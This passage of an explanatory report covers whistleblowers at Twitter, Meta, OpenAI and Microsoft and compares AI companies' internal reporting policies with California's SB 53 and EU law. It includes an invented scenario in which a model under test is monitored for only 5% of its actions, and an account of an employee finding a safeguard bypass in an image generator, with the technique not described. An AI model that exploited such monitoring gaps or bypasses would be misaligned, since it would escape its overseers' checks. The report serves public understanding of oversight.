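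Zatko says he told Agrawal in early January 2022 that the committee had received false information. He says he was preparing a corrected report when Agrawal fired him on January 19. He filed complaints with the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department on July 6, and testified to the Senate in September. The FTC, which enforces companies' privacy promises to American consumers, already had an order against Twitter.

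Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". It called his complaint a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said its timing was opportunistic, since Elon Musk was then trying to get out of his agreement to buy the company. A person familiar with Zatko's time there told CNN that Twitter had investigated several of his claims around the time of his dismissal and found them unpersuasive. Zatko's lawyers said he had begun preparing his disclosure before Musk became involved. Twitter had agreed that June to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation, but the settlement did not resolve any questions about the slides.

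Even if he was a bad manager, he could have been right about the slides, and the directors could have checked by asking for the underlying data. But they first had to know that their head of security disputed the slides. Twitter dismissed him before he delivered the correction, which left it to the chief executive, whose own presentation was in question, to tell them. Twitter could have avoided the problem by having its head of security meet the committee regularly without other executives present, and by requiring the committee's consent to dismiss him.

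### Attaullah Baig's letters about WhatsApp

In October 2022, two months after Zatko's complaint became public, Attaullah Baig presented a list of security failures to about ten senior executives at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. One of them asked whether WhatsApp would face the same consequences as "Mudge at Twitter". Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, recounts the exchange in a lawsuit he filed in September 2025. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reproduces much of the lawsuit, which gives only his side.

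Baig alleges that a test in September 2021 showed about 1,500 engineers could access users' data, including contact details and profile photographs, and copy it without leaving a trace. He believed this breached a 2020 FTC privacy order against the company. By his account, he raised such problems about five times with a supervisor, who told him to work on other things. He then went to Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, who asked him for a full written account. The supervisor called it "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and warned that another executive would fire him for it. Within three days Baig received his first negative feedback, and in November he received a formal warning about disrespectful communication.

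In March 2023, the supervisor told Baig not to put in writing that WhatsApp was violating the order, because he was not a lawyer and the statement might come out in a lawsuit. Companies often give engineers this advice, and he could still have described who had access to what. But in April another manager told him to discuss the order only with one particular WhatsApp lawyer. If that is accurate, executives reading later security reports would have learned about technical gaps without learning that the head of security thought they were illegal.

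Baig wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel in January 2024. He complained to the SEC that November and told Zuckerberg about the complaint in a second letter on December 4. In January 2025 he filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. Meta had an internal investigator look into his treatment, but Baig thought the investigator was handling the matter as an ordinary personnel case. "This is not a sexual harassment", he objected on February 4. "This is about the company". Six days later Meta told him he would lose his job for poor performance, as part of a wider round of layoffs.

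Baig concluded that hackers were taking over 500,000 WhatsApp accounts every day. He based this on a tool for recovering hacked accounts, which was available to 5% of users and restored about 25,000 accounts a day. His conclusion holds only if those users were typical and the recovered accounts had been hacked recently, but some people may have been locked out for months. Still, 25,000 recoveries a day is a strong argument for the tool, which Baig says Meta withdrew in December 2024.

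Carl Woog, a WhatsApp spokesman, called the lawsuit a familiar tactic in which someone fired for poor performance makes distorted claims about former colleagues' work. On March 23, 2026, a federal magistrate judge dismissed the case but left Baig free to try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged the elements of securities or wire fraud, or that he had reported violations of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The law he relied on protects employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which do not automatically include weak security. The ruling did not settle whether WhatsApp was secure or why Meta fired him.

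Meta has since asked the court to permanently dismiss a fourth version of the complaint. It argues that Baig still has not shown that the managers he accuses knew about the reports the law might protect, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. An employee who reports confidentially to a regulator may therefore find retaliation harder to prove than one who tells his manager, even though confidentiality is meant to protect him.

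### Jason Sattizahn and the deleted recording

Zatko and Baig fought over how much evidence would reach the people at the top. Jason Sattizahn, who studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, alleges that the company had some evidence deleted. In an April 2023 interview in Germany, a mother told him and a colleague that she did not let her sons talk to strangers through the headset. Her teenage son interrupted to say that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn says his superior then ordered the researchers to delete the recording of the teenager's claim and all written notes of it. Jon Swaine and Naomi Nix reported this in the Washington Post in September 2025, after Sattizahn and other current and former employees had given documents to Congress.

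The group alleges that Meta's lawyers began screening sensitive research after Haugen's disclosures, and sometimes edited or blocked it. Sattizahn lost his job in 2024, after what he describes as disputes with managers over these restrictions. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 9, 2025, alongside Cayce Savage, another former researcher. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), Savage accused Meta of responding to outside scrutiny with features it knew to be "inefficient and largely unused".

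Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. That could justify destroying a recording of a young child, but it is a weaker reason for keeping no record that a family had reported adults propositioning a boy under ten, since that record could be anonymous. The number of approved studies does not resolve the group's complaint either, which was about what lawyers removed from research as well as what they refused to allow.

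## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 to 2024: warnings to boards and lawyers

Peiter Zatko lost his job at Twitter before he could give the directors his version of the evidence. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the chief scientist gave directors his evidence about the chief executive, Sam Altman, without Altman finding out. The directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, but he had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

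### The case against Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise money, with the non-profit's board in control of both. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, benefits humanity. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Any four of the six directors could replace the chief executive, Sam Altman, who lacked the power Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta to replace the directors. Altman was one of the six, along with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work at OpenAI.

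Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In May 2026, he testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an earlier deposition, he said he had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". Toner testified at the same trial that the board's decision began partly when Sutskever confided in her, Fortune (2026) reported. She said the directors saw a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause.

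The three outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most of the memo was about how Altman managed people, but one episode concerned safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever alleged that, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, Altman misrepresented the opinion of a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, about this review to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. His memo suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, but he knew of no one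 who had done so. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors had other grounds for distrust. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But interviewing employees would have risked alerting Altman, so the secrecy that allowed the warning to reach the directors also limited how well they could check it. They could have put Altman on leave and hired an outside law firm to investigate. Sutskever thought the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

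### A dismissal that lasted five days

The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Brockman quit the same day. He later said in an interview with Farnam Street that by the next morning he and others were at Altman's house designing a backup company.

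The board couldn't keep the support even of the chief executives it appointed to replace Altman. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him, but as interim chief executive she worked to bring him back. Her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", publicly expressed regret for his part and signed the letter too. By November 22 Altman had agreed to return under a new board, which kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

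The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them. But OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's money and computers, and the directors controlled neither. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to be allowed to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors published no examples to support their decision, so they were asking several hundred employees to risk their savings on trust. Convincing examples might have won over enough of them for the dismissal to stand.

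The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed witnesses and reviewed thousands of documents. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* says Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after the investigation "exonerated him". According to OpenAI's more qualified published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

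This investigation came closer to resolving the executives' concern than anything the old board had done, because most of the directors who oversaw it had taken no part in the dispute. But the summary did not specify which allegations were true. As for punishment, Sutskever lost his board seat and left OpenAI in May 2024, though he says he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company better.

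### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, had also gone to the board, but openly and about security. He worked on the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. That year he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

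Aschenbrenner described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He showed the memo to colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. Within days, managers told him they were very unhappy about this, apparently because the directors had pressed them about security. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR representative told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He admits he could have been more diplomatic.

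OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. He says the leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments several months earlier. He says employees often did this at the time, and that he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he did not at first remember who had received the document.

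He says a company lawyer had earlier asked him about his views on AGI, whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he had done during the November crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter supporting Altman.

OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his dismissal, according to The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he was being dismissed rather than warned because he already had a warning over the memo. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI regards the leak as the cause of the dismissal and the earlier warning as a reason for the harsher penalty. But directors are part of the company, and their job is to oversee its managers. If OpenAI did warn him for writing to them,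 that warning was itself retaliation, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

It is harder to tell whether he was right about security. The New York Times linked his memo to a break-in in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from employees' discussions of its technology. Executives told staff about it in April but did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined, according to CryptoSlate. But Aschenbrenner describes an incident from after he had joined and written the memo, so OpenAI's answer may be about a different one. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner says managers called security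 their top priority but did not prioritise it when it required serious resources. The directors asked questions, but nothing public shows that they had anyone independent check the answers.

Sutskever and Aschenbrenner both reached directors, but only Sutskever did so without management knowing. A director who asks managers about points from an employee's memo can easily reveal who wrote it, especially if the author has already shown it to some of them. OpenAI again cited the handling of sensitive information as its reason when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

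### The price of criticising OpenAI after leaving

None of Aschenbrenner's equity had vested, but OpenAI offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed an exit agreement. He refused. Most departing employees had more to lose, because OpenAI was threatening to take back their vested equity.

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which is the stake in a company that employees earn over several years as part of their pay. This equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

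Piper's second article, on May 22, described how OpenAI got people to sign. According to Vox, the company gave at least two former employees seven days to decide. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events in which a private company's shareholders can sell their shares for cash. He would have kept his equity but might have had no way to sell it.

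Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He risked losing equity worth about $2 million, according to TIME. He thought it made up around 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to publish its secrets. His public comments about his decision helped expose the terms he had rejected.

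Futurism reported OpenAI's response that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Altman apologised on May 18 and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign papers he hasn't read closely. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

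On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not. It also removed the ban on criticizing the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

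The exit terms probably did little to stop employees from raising concerns while they worked at OpenAI, since many did not know about them until they left. But under those terms, a researcher who resigned because managers had ignored a warning could not safely tell former colleagues, future recruits or the public. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. If all of them had signed the old agreement, outsiders would have learned little about why they left.

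### A right to warn

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on June 4, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

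1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let them raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
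4. It will not retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public. William Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the aim was to have concerns addressed without trusting the company to handle them alone. He also distinguished trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions.

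The four principles would have helped Aschenbrenner, who says he was punished for writing to the board under his own name. They would have helped Arturo Béjar less, whose email to Zuckerberg went unanswered, because they don't require anyone to examine a concern, decide on it or reply. They also don't specify who judges whether a process has failed. An employee could decide that it had failed after a month of silence, while the company could say it was still investigating.

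The letter described no specific incidents, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked what the group was leaving out. But Kokotajlo gave reporters an example others could check. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the joint safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first but later confirmed it.

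OpenAI replied to the letter that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and said employees could already raise concerns through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI and other AI companies have since published reporting policies.

In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI insiders took the dispute to the SEC, which forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it. They complained that the company's agreements had made no exception for such reports, and that employees had to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and give up any government reward for a tip. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

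### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, who managed software engineers at Microsoft, had to find out which of two companies was responsible for a risk he had noticed. He did not work on image generation, but in his spare time he tested Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool for generating images from written descriptions, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In late 2023 he found what he considered a vulnerability that let users bypass some of the model's safeguards and create violent or sexual images.

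Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft on December 1, 2023, and Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself. That made some technical sense because OpenAI had built the model, but Microsoft chose the model's safeguards in Copilot Designer and could have taken the product offline. At OpenAI, Jones was just a member of the public. He says the company never replied to him.

On December 14 Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn, asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it was safer. He told his managers about the letter, partly because Microsoft had gained a non-voting seat on that board. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted at once and would email him the reasons. Jones deleted it. He says the email never came, though he asked for an explanation several times.

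A company's lawyers can have good reasons to keep an unfixed vulnerability private, since attackers might learn from public discussion of it. Microsoft later said it had encouraged Jones to use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. But he had used one two weeks earlier and been referred to another company.

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. The technology news site 404 Media traced them to a group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, among other tools. On January 30, Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated his report and found that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report on December 1.

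If so, specialists had examined the vulnerability promptly, and the failure was that nobody told Jones the result. But his concern had also grown, because he was now finding that Copilot Designer produced disturbing images without any trick. The phrase "car accident" could return a woman in underwear kneeling beside a wreck, and "pro-choice" returned demons threatening infants. Testing whether a particular technique defeats a filter doesn't establish what the product shows to someone who types an ordinary phrase.

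On March 6 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to FTC chair Lina Khan. He said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft over three months to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. He had then asked the company to add warnings and to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone. He asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents and an investigation of the legal department's decisions.

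Microsoft said it had arranged meetings for him with product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI. Some people with relevant knowledge had therefore listened to his concern, and Microsoft may have judged that the images did not justify withdrawing the product. He still worked there when he wrote the letters, so his case is mainly about whether Microsoft examined his concern properly, not about being fired.

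The product changed within two days of those letters, after CNBC had published his findings. By March 8 Copilot Designer was blocking "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, and warning users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. It also blocked requests for images of teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, which it had produced earlier that week. Microsoft said it was continually adjusting its controls and did not credit Jones. The timing suggests that publicity led Microsoft to block at least those phrases, which three months of internal reports had not done. CNBC found that the prompt "car accident" still produced pictures of bodies and pools of blood.

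## What AI companies' reporting policies and the laws behind them promise

When Shane Jones reported a flaw in an image generator, he did not know who would examine it or when he would hear back. OpenAI has since published rules on both points for its own workers. It released a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it on January 12, 2026 with the thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, judged the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI company.

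### Two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangers people in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI wants employees to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work first, and to escalate any that remain unresolved. They can then go to the compliance office or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that the office manages. People who use the hotline can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions.

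A misconduct investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. When someone raises an AI safety concern at OpenAI, compliance staff and subject experts instead ask whether "the right decision makers" decided "based on sufficient information". OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers may conclude that the appropriate people have already made a business or policy decision. Otherwise, they may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

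The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the risks of new models and recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can override it. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, urged OpenAI to end that power. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns had been dealt with. Of the two bodies, only the committee can overrule the executives, but under the policy an employee's concern reaches the committee only if the reviewers forward it.

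### One concern, day by day

In this invented example, an OpenAI engineer thinks a new model isn't monitored closely enough during testing. The model can run programs and browse the web, but the monitoring software checks only 5% of its actions, and nobody reads the alerts at night. The head of the test tells her that fuller monitoring would delay the launch. On a Monday, with six weeks of testing left, she files a report through the Integrity Line.

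Her report's track depends on whether the head of the test knowingly broke a company rule, which she may not know. OpenAI gives weaknesses in monitoring as an example of an AI safety concern, and it treats a breach of its AI policies as misconduct only if intentional. If a company rule requires full monitoring and he knowingly ignored it, she is reporting misconduct. If he forgot the rule, or no such rule exists, the model is just as dangerous, but she is reporting an AI safety concern unless the weak monitoring also breaks the law.

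| Day | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She files the report | She files the report |
| 2 | OpenAI aims to have acknowledged it | No target |
| No fixed day | OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator | Compliance staff consult experts |
| No fixed day | The investigator judges whether anyone broke a rule | The reviewers judge whether the right people decided on enough information |
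| No fixed day | The investigator agrees the outcome with a manager | The reviewers close the matter or escalate it |
| 30 | She gets an update, unless there are extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| 42 | The test ends | The test ends |
| On closing | OpenAI tells her the outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | Compliance staff tell her that the review is over |

The misconduct track could stall in several places. OpenAI may not investigate a report that is too vague, but a more detailed one might reveal who wrote it. The investigator must also agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager", who could be the person responsible for the launch. The 30-day promise is only for an update, so OpenAI could truthfully tell her on day 30 that the investigation was continuing, and the test could finish 12 days later with the monitoring unchanged.

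On the AI safety track, the review itself has no deadline, and the policy does not require the experts to come from outside the team whose work she is questioning. The bigger problem is that the experts are asked whether the right person made the decision with sufficient information. If they find that the head of the test had authority over the monitoring and knew about both the 5% and the unread alerts, they could close the case without anyone independent judging whether 5% was enough.

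OpenAI has a reasonable argument for limiting the review this way. Compliance staff cannot judge how much monitoring a model needs, and a team would never finish anything if each disagreement reopened its technical decisions. The question also catches one serious kind of failure. At Boeing, it would have revealed that Michael Teal approved MCAS without knowing the ten-second test result. But it would have let his rejection of Curtis Ewbank's airspeed proposal stand, even though he was responsible for the schedule.

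Neither track includes an appeal if the engineer disagrees with OpenAI's answer. She could file a second report, but it would go to the same office. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that employees can also report to a director or a board committee. Yet the policy's examples of where to take a concern include neither, and Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him an official warning for writing to directors. The policy is much clearer about reporting outside the company. It explicitly allows employees to report to any government authority without telling OpenAI first, and it links to the California attorney general's hotline.

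Employees have no similar right to go to the press. OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). The Right to Warn letter had asked companies to allow more disclosure than this.

The new policy is still an improvement. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) sent concerns about research or launches to the teams responsible for them, so the engineer's report in the example would have gone back to the people running the test. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least partly. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI said the new policy still lacks, among other things, a way to appeal and any published measure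 of whether the system works.

### What other companies publish

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish a reporting policy. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on managing the risks of its most powerful models. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In the first version of the published policy, employees reported suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also responsible for keeping the commitments. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president.

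Anthropic revised the reporting policy in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. According to the update log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revision added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route would suit the engineer in the example, who could ask whether 5% monitoring was allowed before accusing anyone.

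But a channel for reporting broken commitments covers only commitments the company has made. If Anthropic had never promised a particular level of monitoring, weak monitoring might not be a breach. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause development. Employees cannot report a breach of a promise that the company has withdrawn. In late 2025, however, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its internal rules also covered credible safety concerns that involved no breach of a specific policy.

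The other large American developers publish less:

- Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct explains where employees can take concerns and forbids retaliation.
- Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that outsiders cannot read. Meta said in 2026 that it was writing a procedure for AI risks, under which all reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, among others.
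- xAI has no public policy, but it says its employees are protected if they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Meta's planned procedure would bring concerns to someone with the power to act. But a chief AI officer is usually also responsible for how fast the company's models improve, so this could repeat Boeing's problem with Teal.

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points drawn from international standards and from risks specific to AI. In July 2026 it gave these results, which can be set beside the overall scores that the Future of Life Institute gave in late 2025:

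| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Investigation process, July 2026 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Right to appeal, July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works, July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small differences in these scores mean little. The institute gives no points where it has no information, and it relies partly on companies' answers to a questionnaire. Google outscores OpenAI without publishing a full policy because it described its rules privately. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the questionnaire, which it had not done in late 2025. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, although its new policy describes this kind of reporting.

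OpenAI also gets full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its policy sets those deadlines only for the misconduct track. The score is therefore misleading for employees with concerns about AI safety, who are the ones most likely to interest the institute.

The zeros in the last row are more informative because they show that none of the AI companies regularly publishes figures on internal reports and their outcomes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether employees use these channels or what happens when they do. Boeing, by contrast, publishes how many requests for investigation its ethics office receives and what share of its cases it substantiates.

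A company's treatment of its critics can also differ from its written policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta said she had violated the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's enforcement of the agreement undermined an otherwise reasonable policy.

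AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders provide a little evidence of what AI employees think. Many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. One insider felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using the official channels. These comments show that some employees distrust the channels, but not how many do. AIWI gathered them while campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

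A newer survey could help answer that. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people know of, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to rank the companies. Because respondents volunteer and need not name their employer, the results will still be a rough guide to what the average employee thinks.

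### California's SB 53

The companies' promises may be hard to enforce, so employees also need protection in law. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an internal policy does not usually create rights an employee can enforce in court, AIWI warns. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. That is fair in principle, because reporting a concern should not protect an employee from criticism of poor work. But Facebook, Twitter and Meta all cited poor performance when they dismissed Sophie Zhang, Peiter Zatko and Attaullah Baig, and such disputes are usually about whether that was the real reason.

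California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law in the United States to protect AI whistleblowers specifically, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The act also protects covered employees who report these problems to someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate.

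The act covers only some employees and some dangers. Employees are covered if they are responsible for assessing or dealing with critical safety risks. An engineer who runs the monitoring system would probably qualify, but a colleague who designs the app's menus and happens to see the alerts might not. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The engineer might reasonably believe that weak monitoring makes a disaster more likely but be unable to point to a specific danger. She would have a stronger case if the company had published a commitment to monitor its models more closely, because the act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

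For concerns that do qualify, SB 53 fills some of the gaps in OpenAI's AI safety track. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share these reports with officers and directors every quarter, so the directors should hear about the engineer's concern even if compliance staff have closed it. By contrast, Zatko said that what Twitter's board learned about security depended on what executives chose to put on the slides.

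In January 2026 AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly notice of employees' rights that the act requires. It also did not set out a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, as AIWI acknowledged, but employees could not tell from the policy. OpenAI appears to go further than the law by opening its anonymous channel to the whole workforce.

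SB 53 doesn't give the reporter an appeal or set a deadline for the company's decision. A company could comply by sending the engineer accurate monthly updates until long after the test had finished. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with matching protections and the same requirement for an internal channel, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Deadlines and public disclosure in Europe

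The European Union's Directive is stricter about time, because its limits of seven days and three months apply to every report it covers. But it covers only breaches of EU law, not every danger. An engineer in Dublin would have to believe that the weak monitoring might breach an EU law such as the AI Act. OpenAI's policy has an appendix for EU countries where the company employs at least 50 people, and it protects good-faith reports there even if it is unclear how the law applies.

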